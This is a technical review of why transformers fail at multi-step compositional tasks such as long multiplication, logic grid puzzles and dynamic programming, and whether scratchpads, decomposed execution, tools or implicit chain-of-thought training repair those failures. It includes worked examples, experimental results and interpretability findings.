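# Transformer failures on multi-step compositional tasks, and whether explicit decomposition repairs them

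## Compositional tasks, scratchpads and what counts as decomposition

Solving a compositional task means combining the results of simpler steps, where later steps depend on earlier ones. In long multiplication, for example, the solver multiplies single digits, carries, shifts and adds. Other examples are logic grid puzzles, in which the solver uses a few clues to work out who lives in which house, and dynamic programming methods, which solve a large problem by storing and reusing the answers to smaller ones. Each step is easy, but it is hard to complete a long series of them correctly and in the right order.

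Transformers are the neural networks behind almost all large language models. In the early 2020s, they did much worse on multi-step compositional tasks than their performance on the individual steps would suggest. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) made multiplication, logic grids and one dynamic programming problem the standard tests of this weakness. Researchers have offered three explanations. A model may rely on subgraph matching, recalling pieces of computation seen in training instead of applying a general rule. One pass through the network may allow too few sequential steps for the whole computation. Or the model may follow the right procedure with a per-step accuracy (the probability that it carries out one step correctly, given the state it starts from) slightly below one, so that errors accumulate over a long task. The usual remedy is decomposition, but people use that word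 for several procedures that fix different faults.

### How a transformer produces text

A transformer reads text as tokens, words or fragments of words, and passes them through a fixed stack of layers. In each layer, every position gathers information from earlier positions and then transforms it. The top layer yields a probability for every possible next token, and a decoding rule picks one, such as the most likely. Software appends that token to the text, and the network runs again on the longer text. *Position* (2026), a paper on context management, describes this loop as a triple of a fixed model, a fixed decoding rule, and a context manager that chooses which text enters the model's limited window at each turn. In the simplest case, the context manager only appends the new token.

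A transformer has the same number of layers however hard the problem is. He, Fan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Ceiling of a Task* that a longer input makes the computation wider but not deeper, and that depth grows only when the model produces a token and takes it back in as input. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) calculated an upper bound on the longest chain of elementary operations that can occur between one token and the next in Google's Gemma 3 models. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the bound is 11,322 + 20·log₂T, where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the text therefore adds only 20 operations, and the bound is 11,662 at the longest text the model supports. These are operations such as adding or multiplying two numbers, so a single step of ordinary reasoning could require many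 of them.

This explains why transformers are said both to be incapable of serial computation and to be capable of it when they write out their reasoning. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (2025) restates both claims with the missing conditions. If a problem's steps cannot be done in parallel, a fixed transformer that runs a constant number of times cannot solve it at every size n, but the same transformer can if the number of runs grows with n. Some newer designs loosen this limit by doing more computation inside the network. The models in *Internalizing Chain-of-thought into Looped Transformers* (2026), for example, apply one shared block several times before emitting each token, which moves part of the written work into the network's hidden state.

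### A worked example

A computation graph shows one run of an algorithm. Each node is an intermediate value, and each arrow leads from a value to one computed from it. Reasoning depth is the length of the longest chain of dependent steps in the graph.

Take the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], a sample problem from Dziri and colleagues. The task is to choose numbers with the largest possible sum, with no two of them adjacent in the list. Checking all 32 possible selections would work here, but the count doubles with every extra number. Dynamic programming avoids this. Let a_i be the number at position i, and let dp_i be the best sum available from position i to the end. At each position there are two options: skip a_i, which leaves dp_(i+1), or take it, which rules out its neighbour and leaves a_i + dp_(i+2). Hence

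dp_i = max(dp_(i+1), a_i + dp_(i+2), 0),

where the zero stands for choosing nothing. The last two positions have no room for the full formula, so their values come straight from the list.

| Position | Number | Calculation | dp value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | max(2, 0) | 2 |
| 4 | 5 | max(5, 2, 0) | 5 |
| 3 | 1 | max(5, 1 + 2, 0) | 5 |
| 2 | 2 | max(5, 2 + 5, 0) | 7 |
| 1 | 3 | max(7, 3 + 5, 0) | 8 |

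The best sum is 8. To find which numbers produce it, we work forward from position 1. Since dp_1 equals 3 + dp_3, we take the 3, which rules out the 2 next to it. At position 3, taking the 1 would give only 3, while dp_3 is 5, so we skip it. At position 4, dp_4 equals the number itself, 5, so we take it, which rules out the final 2. The chosen numbers are 3 and 5.

The values dp_5 and dp_4 depend only on the list, dp_3 depends on both of them, dp_2 depends on dp_3 and dp_4, and dp_1 depends on dp_2 and dp_3. The longest chain runs from the list through dp_4, dp_3 and dp_2 to dp_1, so the depth is 4. Choosing the numbers adds 5 more steps, because whether a position is free depends on the decision just before it, for a total depth of 9, or 2n − 1 for a list of n numbers. Dziri and colleagues divide the same computation into smaller steps (sums, maxima and comparisons), so their graphs are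 deeper, and depth figures are comparable only when they use the same definition of a step.

A deep textbook solution does not prove that a task is inherently serial, because a different algorithm for the same task may be shallower. This recurrence, for example, can be rewritten as a product of small matrices, with "max" in place of addition and addition in place of multiplication. Since the grouping of such a product doesn't affect the result, a machine could combine neighbours in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and reach the best sum in roughly log₂n rounds.

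Reasoning width is meant to capture how many values a solver must hold at once. Dziri and colleagues compute it from the most common distance between a node and its nearest input. They also use a simpler measure, average parallelism, which is the number of nodes divided by the depth. The list problem has 15 nodes (five inputs, five dp values and five decisions) and a depth of 9, so its average parallelism is about 1.7. Long multiplication is wider because most of its digit products don't depend on each other.

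In-distribution problems are of the kinds and sizes seen in training, and out-of-distribution problems fall outside them. For the list task, Dziri and colleagues trained on lists of up to five numbers, each between −5 and 5, and tested out-of-distribution performance on lists of six to ten. Success on the longer lists would be length generalization, which means solving problems longer than any seen in training. The recurrence is the same at every length, so a solver that has the rule needs nothing new for longer lists. A solver that depends on stored pieces soon runs out of them, because the number of possible lists grows from 161,051 at length five to about 26 billion at length ten.

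### Four procedures under one name

The most familiar form of decomposition is writing the steps out in one context. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes in free text before its answer. On the list problem, the model would write that dp_5 is 2, then that dp_4 is 5, and so on, with each written value becoming input for the steps after it. This addresses the depth limit directly, because the nine-step chain no longer has to fit into one pass. The written text does seem to help produce the answer. When He and colleagues erased the chains of open reasoning models (language models trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering) on two sets of mathematics problems, accuracy fell by 0.52 to 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1. But if the model writes a wrong value, such as 4 for dp_4, the error stays in the context, where later steps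 can inherit it.

A scratchpad is a series of intermediate steps that a model learns to write, or sees in examples, in a fixed format before its answer. Nye and colleagues used scratchpads in 2021 to teach models procedures such as addition. For the list problem, Dziri and colleagues generated scratchpads automatically from a template that spells out every maximum and every decision. Scratchpad training gives the model a procedure that it would have to devise itself if it wrote its steps freely. Such training could therefore correct a model's reliance on subgraph matching, provided that the model learns the rule for each step and not just what scratchpads of a certain length look like.

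In decomposed execution, the task runs as separate model calls, each given one subtask and only the context it needs. One call might receive the numbers 1, 5 and 2 with the instruction to compute max(5, 1 + 2, 0), and return 5 without seeing the list. Only the context manager changes; the model stays the same. This could repair errors that come from long or already faulty contexts, and it lets an outside checker intervene between calls. It cannot help with a step that the model gets wrong even in a clean context, and a wrong result still causes problems if the next call receives it. *Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (2026) treats the best subtask size as an open question: subtasks that are too large bring back the degradation that splitting was meant to avoid, while very small ones use much of the computation to summarise and pass along state.

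Answering subquestions in separate contexts lowers accuracy, at least on ordinary questions. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) tested an assistant built on the same base model as Anthropic's Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The assistant got 86.0% right with chain of thought, 85.6% when it split each question into subquestions and answered them all in one context, and 81.8% when it answered them in separate contexts. With example questions and answers but no written reasoning, it got 79.7%. When the prompt contained a misleading cue, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user, accuracy dropped by 11.3 points with chain of thought but only 3.6 with separate contexts. These questions take only a few steps each, so the results are weak evidence about chains of hundreds of steps.

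In the remaining procedure, the model writes a short program for the recurrence and an interpreter runs it. For practical purposes the interpreter's per-step accuracy is one, whether the list has five numbers or five million, so execution is no longer subject to the depth limit or the accumulation of errors. The model still has to recognise the problem, write the right recurrence and copy the input correctly. A proof checker has a related role, rejecting any proposed step that does not follow from the earlier ones. Success with either tool is good evidence about the whole system but weak evidence that the transformer can compose steps, because the tool did the composing or the checking.

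### The factored cognition hypothesis

The broader claim behind decomposed execution is the factored cognition hypothesis, which predates these experiments and was originally about people. It holds that hard thinking can be split into small subtasks, each solvable with little context.

One source is *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), an essay that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first posted in January 2016. It describes a man, Hugh, with a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and offered it as the best precise definition he had of a person's enlightened judgment. Commenters asked how the regress stops. One answer was that Hugh should answer what he can directly and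 pass down only smaller pieces of the rest. The list problem works the same way. The question about dp_1 leads to questions about dp_2 and dp_3, and the questions end at values that can be read off the list.

Ought, a non-profit research organisation, took up the idea as an empirical project, which it described in 2018. *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions a person can answer in 15 minutes with a computer. It then asks whether any task would remain out of reach if this person could delegate up to 100 tasks to fast copies of themselves, each with 15 minutes and 100 assistants of their own. The workers could run a known algorithm by each carrying out one instruction, but it is unclear whether people with 15 minutes each could find the right algorithm in the first place.

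An exchange under Christiano's essay shows how far intuitions differ. A reader asked what ten levels of people could achieve if each had one day and ten questions to pass down, which amounts to about 1.1 billion working days. Christiano guessed that they could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The reader replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus. The central difficulty is that people build up concepts over months, and under HCH all of that understanding has to pass through questions and answers.

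The hypothesis matters for overseeing AI because some tasks are too large for any person to judge the result. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of designing a transit system. In the method it proposes, iterated amplification, a person splits a question into subquestions, copies of the current model answer them, and the person combines the answers. The model is then trained to reproduce the combined result, and the cycle repeats with the improved model. Each round requires only that a person coordinating several copies does better than one copy alone, and a ten percent improvement would be enough. How far many rounds can go depends on the factored cognition hypothesis. The hypothesis also matters for supervising individual reasoning steps, which must be small enough for people to understand. Ought's later primer,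 also called *Factored Cognition*, contrasts systems supervised in this way with systems that people judge only by their final results.

The researchers acknowledged that their early experiments did not test the hypothesis. Christiano and colleagues got amplification to work on five algorithmic tasks with tens of thousands of example decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of solved examples. But a hand-written program decomposed the tasks, and they pointed out that this doesn't show whether people can decompose interesting real tasks. At the end of that year, Ought (2018) likewise described its experiments with human participants as exploratory and not intended to provide substantial evidence either way.

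Evidence in favour would come from workers who each see only a small piece of a problem and together match or beat a single worker who sees all of it, when nobody has supplied the algorithm. The evidence would be stronger if the result held as the problems grew. The list problem cannot provide this evidence, because whoever writes down the recurrence has already done the hard thinking. Evidence against would be that the workers still do worse than the single worker however many calls the system makes, or that subtasks need more and more context as the whole task grows. The four-point drop that Radhakrishnan and colleagues found with separate contexts counts slightly against it, though they tested one 2023 model on short questions. A long run that fails because individual steps are noisy counts for much less, since a better model or repeated sampling might fix the steps without changing the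 decomposition.

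## Training and prompting tests on multiplication, logic puzzles and dynamic programming

Dziri and colleagues gave language models three tasks, including the list problem, between January and May 2023. Each task has an exact algorithm, so they could generate problems of any size, draw the correct computation graph for each one and compare it with what a model wrote. They mainly tested the versions of OpenAI's GPT-3, ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5) and GPT-4 available at the time.

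The multiplication problems ranged from one digit by one digit to five digits by five digits, and their graphs follow the school method of digit products, carries and shifted partial products. In the logic puzzles, each house in a row has several attributes, such as the owner's name, favourite sport and car, and the task is to fill in the whole table from clues like "Arnold is in the third house". The main experiments used four simple kinds of clue. The graphs for these puzzles come from a greedy solver that always fills the cell needing the fewest clues. In the list problem, the model had to mark every number as chosen or not chosen, which is stricter than asking for the best sum.

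Without worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 got 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right and ChatGPT got 55%. On all three tasks, accuracy dropped from near perfect on the smallest problems to about zero on the largest. Adding solved examples to the prompt changed accuracy little on multiplication and dynamic programming, and lowered it on the logic puzzles. Examples with scratchpads helped GPT-4 for most problem sizes, but its accuracy still fell to zero as the problems grew.

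### Finetuning GPT-3

Dziri and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on the tasks themselves to test whether models fail simply because they have seen few problems of this kind. They used about 1.8 million question-answer pairs for multiplication, 142,000 for the lists and 41,000 for the puzzles. The multiplication problems went up to 3×3 and 4×2 digits, the lists up to five numbers, and the puzzles up to four houses with four attributes.

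GPT-3 then solved held-out problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. The same thing happened when the researchers split the problems by the depth or width of their graphs.

The in-distribution success is weaker evidence of learning than it looks. There are 177,155 lists of one to five integers between −5 and 5, and the 142,000 training lists cover four fifths of them. A held-out list of five integers has 50 neighbours that differ from it in a single number, and about 40 of those were in the training set. A model could do well on such lists by interpolating between stored cases, so only the larger problems test whether it has learned the rule.

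Dziri and colleagues finetuned GPT-3 on scratchpads, which should make the rule easier to learn because they write out each step, such as every digit product and carry in multiplication. The training problems were products of up to 3×2 digits, logic puzzles of up to four houses with four attributes, and dynamic programming problems on lists of five numbers. The model was again nearly perfect on in-distribution problems and failed on those outside the distribution. The researchers concluded that even direct instruction in the steps had not taught the model operations it could apply generally.

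However, their format made generalization unnecessarily hard. The multiplication scratchpad labels the partial products A and B, which is enough for a 3×2 problem, but a 3×3 problem needs a third label, C, that appeared in no training example. The list scratchpad numbers the positions from 0 and starts at the last one, so a list of six numbers begins with dp[5], an index that lists of five never use. The model may not have learned the rule, or it may have learned the rule but tied it to particular labels. The researchers tried several multiplication scratchpads, from wordy to concise, and kept the one that worked best. They acknowledged that other formats might perform differently, and later researchers found some that carry over to longer problems.

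Longer training did not improve GPT-3's accuracy on multiplication problems larger than those it was trained on. Neural networks sometimes start to generalize long after they have fitted their training data, a phenomenon called grokking. To look for it, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 for 420,000 steps on answers alone and, separately, for 30,000 steps on scratchpads, at a cost of about $50,000 and $40,000 respectively. Both runs continued far past the point where in-distribution accuracy had levelled off. Even more training might have helped, though the researchers noted that such a slow remedy would be impractical. They also estimated that training on all of the roughly 9.1 billion products of up to 5×5 digits would cost $12 million without scratchpads and $700 million with them.

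They also tested whether the way GPT-3 splits numbers into tokens was to blame. They trained GPT-2 XL, an older and smaller model, from scratch on about 90 million products of up to 4×4 digits, with one token for each digit. It still failed on 3×3 problems, which are well inside its training range. This failure differs from that of GPT-3, which learned the range it trained on but could not go beyond it.

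### Digits that a model can guess

A collapse in accuracy outside the training range could come from recalled pieces of computation or from accumulated errors. Dziri and colleagues argued for recall from three further analyses.

The first concerns answers that are partly right. Some parts of an answer are easy to guess without doing the whole calculation, and relative information gain predicts which parts these are:

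RelativeIG(Y_j, X) = (H(Y_j) − H(Y_j | X)) / H(Y_j)

Here Y_j is one element of the output, such as a digit of the product, and X is a chosen set of input digits. H(Y_j) is the entropy of Y_j, which measures how uncertain its value is across all problems of a given size. H(Y_j | X) is the uncertainty that remains for someone who knows X. The result is 0 if X gives no help and 1 if X settles the matter. It depends only on the task, so researchers can calculate it before they test any model. These are some of the values for products of two five-digit numbers, written with ten digits and a leading zero where necessary:

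| Known input digits | Digit of the product | Relative information gain |
|---|---|---|
| Last digit of both numbers | Last | 1.000 |
| Last digit of one number | Last | 0.223 |
| First digit of both numbers | First | 0.793 |
| First digit of one number | First | 0.199 |
| Last digit of both numbers | Second to last | 0.101 |
| First digit of both numbers | Second | 0.088 |

Two input digits determine the last digit of the product and are usually enough to guess the first, but they help little in predicting the digits next to those. As this would suggest, the models got the first and last digits right far more often than the whole product, with or without scratchpads. They were also good at predicting the order of magnitude and the number of trailing zeros. In the list problem, the first number alone has a relative information gain of 0.69 for whether the solution includes that number, and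 the first three numbers together reach 0.97. The models also got this first decision right more often than any other.

These results show that a model can score well on parts of an answer without doing the full computation, but they don't show that the models did so. A model that followed the school method would also get the last digit of the product right, because the method takes it from the last digits of the two numbers. Although the school method produces the first digit only after all the carries, a mistake in a middle column seldom changes it, so a model that followed the method but made such mistakes would usually get that digit right too.

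*Shattered Compositionality* (2026), a later study that followed transformers through training, gives more direct support. The order in which the transformers learned the digits of a sum matched the correlations in the data, as measured by conditional mutual information, which is closely related to relative information gain. When multiplying a 50-digit number by a single digit, they learned the product from both ends at once, whereas the school method works only from right to left. This suggests that transformers learn easy correlations early in training, but it does not show whether the finished model still relies on them.

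Wrong answers from recent small models also contain a lot of correct information. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems and limited each reply to ten tokens, which left no room for written steps. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B solved 26.5% of the 3×3 problems, but its wrong answers across the whole set were off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit was still correctly odd or even 92.7% of the time, against about 44% by chance. Models of similar size from Meta and Google did no better than chance on this measure. Relative information gain cannot explain this difference between models, because it depends only on the task.

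### Pieces of computation seen in training

In their second analysis, Dziri and colleagues test whether models do better on problems whose parts appeared in training. They define the full computation of a value as the value and everything used to compute it. In the list [3, 2, 1, 5, 2], the full computation of dp_3 involves only the last three numbers, so any training list that ends in 1, 5, 2 contains the same computation. The full computation of dp_1 involves the whole list, so it cannot appear in training if the list was held out.

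For multiplication and the list problem, Dziri and colleagues counted how often the full computation subgraphs in each test problem appeared in the training data. When compared at the same depth, subgraphs from correctly answered problems had appeared significantly more often than those from wrongly answered ones, but both frequencies went to zero for deep subgraphs. This is the main evidence for subgraph matching. They presented it as a correlation suggesting that pattern matching "may be the cause" of the correct answers.

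Problem size is a confounder. Larger problems contain more pieces that are rare in training, and they also take more steps, so a model would fail on them more often whether or not it relied on recall. Comparing pieces of the same depth doesn't control for size, since a shallow piece can belong to a large or small problem.

Problems of the same size also differ in difficulty. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that the product of the total digit count and the non-zero digit count strongly predicts accuracy, so zeros make a problem easier. Bolton and colleagues found that accuracy at a given size falls as more columns produce a carry, though too few 3×4 problems were free of carries to allow a comparison at that size. A fair test of subgraph matching would have to compare problems with similar numbers of digits, zeros and carries.

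The researchers' definition of the measure also has a problem. They took pieces from the graph the model wrote, which may contain mistakes, and searched for them in the training graphs, which contain none. Suppose a model writes 4 for dp_4 when the correct value is 5. Neither that step nor any later step that uses the 4 can match anything in the training data. Wrong answers would therefore get lower frequencies even if the model followed the general rule and made random slips. This must account for some of the reported gap, but the published comparison does not show how much.

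An experiment could avoid these difficulties by removing certain digit combinations from the training data and then testing problems that need them, with size and number of carries held fixed. Accuracy should fall on exactly those problems if the model recalls pieces, and stay about the same if it has learned the general rule. Dziri and colleagues also note that they could not examine the models' internal activations, because OpenAI did not give outsiders access to them.

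### Errors in the written steps

For the third analysis, Dziri and colleagues checked every value in the models' written work and sorted the mistakes into types. In the list problem, for example, a model that writes 4 for dp_4 makes a local error, because its inputs are correct but its calculation is wrong. If it then works out dp_3 as max(4, 1 + 2, 0) = 4, it makes a propagation error, because the arithmetic is right but an input is wrong. If it next writes 7 for dp_2, it makes a restoration error, because the value is correct but the model's own figures give max(4, 2 + 4, 0) = 6. A value counts as fully correct only if it and everything that feeds into it are right.

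The researchers applied this analysis to GPT-4 with scratchpad examples in the prompt and to GPT-3 after scratchpad finetuning. Almost all values in the first layers of the graphs were fully correct, but that share fell sharply towards zero in deeper layers. Propagation errors usually outnumbered local ones. They concluded that the models could carry out single steps, perhaps from memory, but could not plan and combine them.

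A model that combined steps properly and made an occasional slip would produce much the same counts. If it slips at the third step of a ten-step chain, the chain contains one local error and up to seven propagation errors. It would be more informative to know how often a step fails when all its inputs are correct, and whether that rate rises with depth. The sampling settings may also have added slips. The software did not always pick the most likely token, and could choose another whenever the model gave its first choice a probability below 70%. (The same paper includes two propositions on how quickly errors of this kind build up.)

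Restoration errors are harder to explain as slips, because they suggest that the model did not get its answer from its written work. They were common in the list and puzzle tasks, but chance could produce many of them there. A random decision in the list problem is right about half the time because there are only two possible values, and a puzzle cell has only a few.

Multiplication provides better evidence because a model is unlikely to guess a five- or six-digit product. Among the 4×2 problems that GPT-3 answered correctly, which were outside its training range, 82.3% had at least one error in the written steps. Dziri and colleagues suggest that the model had memorized the products, because finished multiplications are common in its original training text and worked steps are rare. If so, the written steps did not always produce the answer. But GPT-3 solved few problems outside its training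 range, so the 82.3% covers only those few and does not show how the model reached its many correct answers within the range.

Given the three analyses, these models probably used shortcuts at least some of the time. The analyses do not establish that recall explains the collapse on larger problems, which could also come from ordinary mistakes or from labels the model had never seen.

### Retests with other prompts and newer models

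The same generation of models did much better with a different prompt. In *Skills-in-Context*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2023) began the prompt with a list of basic operations, then gave a few worked examples, often just two, that named the operation used at each step. With this prompt, text-davinci-003 (the version of GPT-3 that Dziri and colleagues had finetuned), ChatGPT and GPT-4 solved list and addition problems longer than those in the examples with nearly perfect accuracy. Multiplication also improved, but Chen and colleagues do not describe those results as nearly perfect.

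Their list task was somewhat easier because it asked only for the highest sum, not the full set of decisions, which removes about half of the dependent steps. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the view that these models could only match pieces of computation from training. When the operations were spelled out, the models could apply the recurrence at new lengths, which suggests that the earlier format was part of the problem.

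Scores on logic puzzles rose with the first reasoning models. *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up that shares three authors with the 2023 paper, tested models on 1,000 puzzles with two to six houses and two to six attributes. These are harder than the main puzzles of 2023 because they include clues such as "not in this house" or "somewhere to the left", and some require the solver to try an assumption and backtrack. A puzzle with N houses and M attributes has (N!)^M ways to fill in the grid, so four houses with five attributes allow about eight million. The table gives the percentage of puzzles that each model solved completely, grouped by the number of ways to fill in the grid.

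| Model | Under 10³ | 10³ to 10⁶ | 10⁶ to 10¹⁰ | Over 10¹⁰ | All puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 97.2 | 92.1 | 78.0 | 42.5 | 81.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 98.4 | 95.7 | 73.5 | 28.5 | 78.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.7 | 28.9 | 4.0 | 1.0 | 36.2 |
| GPT-4o | 80.0 | 19.6 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 31.7 |

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are reasoning models, and the other two are not. The o1 scores are slightly inflated because Lin and colleagues ran that model three times and kept the best result, but the gap between the two groups in the middle columns is far too large for that to explain. The reasoning models' scores follow the same downward curve as the others, but the drop comes at much larger puzzles.

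Lin and colleagues also sampled 128 answers per puzzle from GPT-4o. In the second size group, at least one of the 128 was right for 92.9% of the puzzles, compared with 19.6% for a single answer. Blind guessing cannot explain this, because the smallest puzzles in that group have 1,296 possible tables, so 128 random guesses would include the solution at most about 10% of the time. GPT-4o could evidently carry out the deductions, but not reliably. Its errors were not just random noise around the right answer, since picking the sample whose entries were most common across all 128 raised accuracy to only 32.1%. On the largest puzzles, at least one of the 128 answers was right only 7% of the time.

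Scores on this benchmark have risen further since then. Skaisgiris, Pammer and colleagues (2026) report in *From Natural Language to Exact Cover* that the top score on the official leaderboard in June 2026 was 91.7%, by OpenAI's o3-mini at the high reasoning setting. LLM Stats' *ZebraLogic* page, which covers eight models, lists 97.3% for Qwen3 VL 235B Thinking and 95.5% for LongCat-Flash-Thinking. Models have therefore nearly solved the 2025 puzzle set, including most of the sizes on which GPT-4o scored close to zero.

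Changing the puzzles can still lower scores. In *MultiZebraLogic* (2025), o3-mini solved 42% (± 5 points) of 4×5 puzzles that contained five irrelevant clues. Skaisgiris and colleagues generated 400 larger puzzles, from 7×5 to 8×10, and found that open models with 20 to 30 billion parameters solved between 0 and 1.25% of them without outside help. But these models were limited to about 30,000 tokens per puzzle, and gpt-oss-20b reached the limit every time without giving an answer, so its score of zero shows only that it ran out of tokens. These results also come from fairly small models and do not show how the best models of late 2026 would do on the same puzzles.

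Newer models have also improved at multiplication. In AIhub's *Why ChatGPT struggles with math* (2024), Yuntian Deng, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, said that GPT-4o struggled even with four-digit numbers, while o1 began to struggle beyond nine digits. *LLM Mental Math* (sanand0, 2025), an informal test, gives each model five attempts at each of seven products, from 12 × 12 to 987,654,321 × 123,456,789. In its June 2026 update, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 each got all 35 attempts right.

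This check is too small to measure reliability. Nearly all of its numbers are runs of consecutive digits, and some of their products may well appear in training text. The comparison with 2025, when no model passed the nine-digit test, is also unreliable because the software rounded the expected answer in that run and may have marked correct replies as wrong. There is stronger evidence of improvement on shorter numbers, since GPT-4 could not reliably multiply three-digit numbers in 2023.

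Some of these models wrote working that differs from the 2023 scratchpads. To multiply by 8,901,234, for example, o3-mini rewrote the number as 9,000,000 − 98,766 and dealt with the two parts separately. It had no template and chose a decomposition that suited the numbers, whereas GPT-3 only had to fill in a fixed format with labelled partial products.

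## What small transformers compute inside when they multiply or chain steps

Dziri and colleagues could not tell from their 2023 tests whether models recalled pieces of computation or applied the right rule with mistakes, partly because they could not look inside OpenAI's models. Other researchers have since looked inside small networks they trained themselves and larger ones with downloadable weights. They read intermediate values from a network's activations, the numbers each layer passes to the next, and alter those numbers to see whether the answer changes. Much of this work examines how networks multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any steps.

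### Why the middle digits are hard

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set the calculation out by column. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at 0, so that a_0 and b_0 are the last digits. Column k collects every product a_i·b_j for which i + j = k. Call their sum s_k and the carry out of the column r_k. Then

t_k = s_k + r_(k−1), c_k = t_k mod 10, r_k = ⌊t_k / 10⌋,

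where t_k is the running total, c_k is the digit of the answer, and column 0 receives no carry. For 2,347 × 5,186 = 12,171,542 this gives:

| Column | Digit products | Carry in | Running total | Digit | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7×6 = 42 | 0 | 42 | 2 | 4 |
| 1 | 4×6 + 7×8 = 80 | 4 | 84 | 4 | 8 |
| 2 | 3×6 + 4×8 + 7×1 = 57 | 8 | 65 | 5 | 6 |
| 3 | 2×6 + 3×8 + 4×1 + 7×5 = 75 | 6 | 81 | 1 | 8 |
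| 4 | 2×8 + 3×1 + 4×5 = 39 | 8 | 47 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 2×1 + 3×5 = 17 | 4 | 21 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 | 2×5 = 10 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 1 |
| 7 | none | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The digit in column 3 depends on ten of the sixteen digit pairs, four in its own column and six through the carry. If the carry were 5 instead of 6, the digit would be 0 instead of 1. Columns further left depend on even more pairs, though the first digit of the product, unlike the middle ones, is easy to guess. But the running total contains everything that later columns need from earlier ones, so a network that has the running total t_2 needs only four more products to find the digit in column 3.

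### Training with steps that gradually disappear

Written steps show a network how to reach the answer during training and hold intermediate values when it answers. Implicit chain of thought keeps only the first use. An early version, *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023), trained a network to predict the internal states of a teacher network that wrote out its steps. Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024) used a simpler method in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*. They train a network to write out its steps, then keep training it while removing the steps from the beginning, a few tokens at a time, until none are left. For 12 × 34, the written steps are 48 + 360 with the digits reversed, and the six tokens are removed one after another.

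They applied this to GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers and 117 million parameters. Ordinary training on questions and answers gave 29% accuracy on 4×4 problems and 1% on 5×5. Gradual removal of the steps raised these to 100% and 95%, and reached 99% on 9×9. These results are in-distribution, because each problem size had its own training set of 808,000 problems. The method is fragile. Of two 9×9 runs that differed only in random seed, one failed, and at 11×11 the network could not internalize all the steps.

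The smallest network in which Bai and colleagues found that the method works on 4×4 problems has two layers with four attention heads each (parallel units that carry information from earlier positions to later ones). They trained it from scratch on 80,800 problems, with all numbers written last digit first. Gradual removal gave 100% accuracy on 1,000 held-out problems. Ordinary training gave about 1%, although 81% of the individual digits were right. Training for 60 epochs instead of 13 did not help, and neither did using a network with 12 layers and eight heads. Under ordinary training, the network learned columns 0 and 1 first, then column 7 and eventually column 2, but never columns 3 to 6.

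The perfect score is much better evidence of a general rule than GPT-3's success on short lists. GPT-3 had trained on most of the possible lists, but this network trained on only about one in a thousand of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers.

Bai and colleagues changed one input digit at a time and found that the middle digits of the failed network's answer did not depend properly on the low-order input digits. They also fitted a linear probe, a simple formula, to estimate the running total from each network's activations. The probe's error was far smaller for the network trained with intermediate steps that were gradually removed than for the failed network.

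In that network, the attention heads form what the researchers call an attention tree. Column 2 of the example needs 3×6, 4×8 and 7×1 as well as the carry from column 1. When the first layer processes the position of the 6, its heads read the 3 and the 6. At the position of the 1 in 5,186, one head reads the 4 and the 8, and another reads the 7 and the 1. The first layer stores the pairs for column 1 at the position of the answer's first digit. To produce the digit for column 2, the second layer's heads read the stored pairs from these positions.

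A head stores a weighted average of two vectors, one for each digit. This average identifies the pair but is not the digits' product, so a later part of the network must do the multiplying. The tree therefore explains how the network brings the right digits together, but not how it turns them into a sum and a carry. Bai and colleagues describe their reverse-engineering as partial.

They tested their diagnosis by repairing ordinary training. Two heads in the second layer received an extra target, the running total for the digit that the network was about to produce, and the training loss became

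L = L_answer + λ · (mean squared error in t_k).

With this addition, the same two-layer network reached 99% accuracy without seeing any written steps, and it developed a similar attention tree. Two layers are therefore enough for 4×4 multiplication, and the earlier network failed because training had not found a working solution. But the researchers supplied the running total, which is part of the algorithm. The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to compose these steps in one pass when someone who knows the decomposition builds it into the training.

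### Other ways to repair ordinary training

Bai and colleagues argue that the standard training recipe, gradient descent on next-token prediction, does not encourage a network to connect distant digits. Other results suggest that this depends heavily on the set-up. GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy with the same recipe and ten times as many problems. MathGLM-2B, a two-billion-parameter model, was trained on a mixture of easier and harder arithmetic. It gets 95% of 4×4 products right without written steps, according to figures that Deng and colleagues collected.

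The order in which a transformer writes the digits of its answer also affects accuracy. In *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers to multiply a five-digit number by a single digit. A model with three attention heads was 89.8% accurate when it wrote the first digit first and 99.3% accurate when it wrote the last digit first. In 47,134 × 9 = 424,206, the column for 1 × 9 passes on a carry only because it receives one. A model that starts from the left has to account for the whole chain of carries before it writes the first digit, but this model's heads covered only three neighbouring digits at a time. After further changes to the training, a tiny transformer reached more than 99.9% accuracy on products of five-digit numbers.

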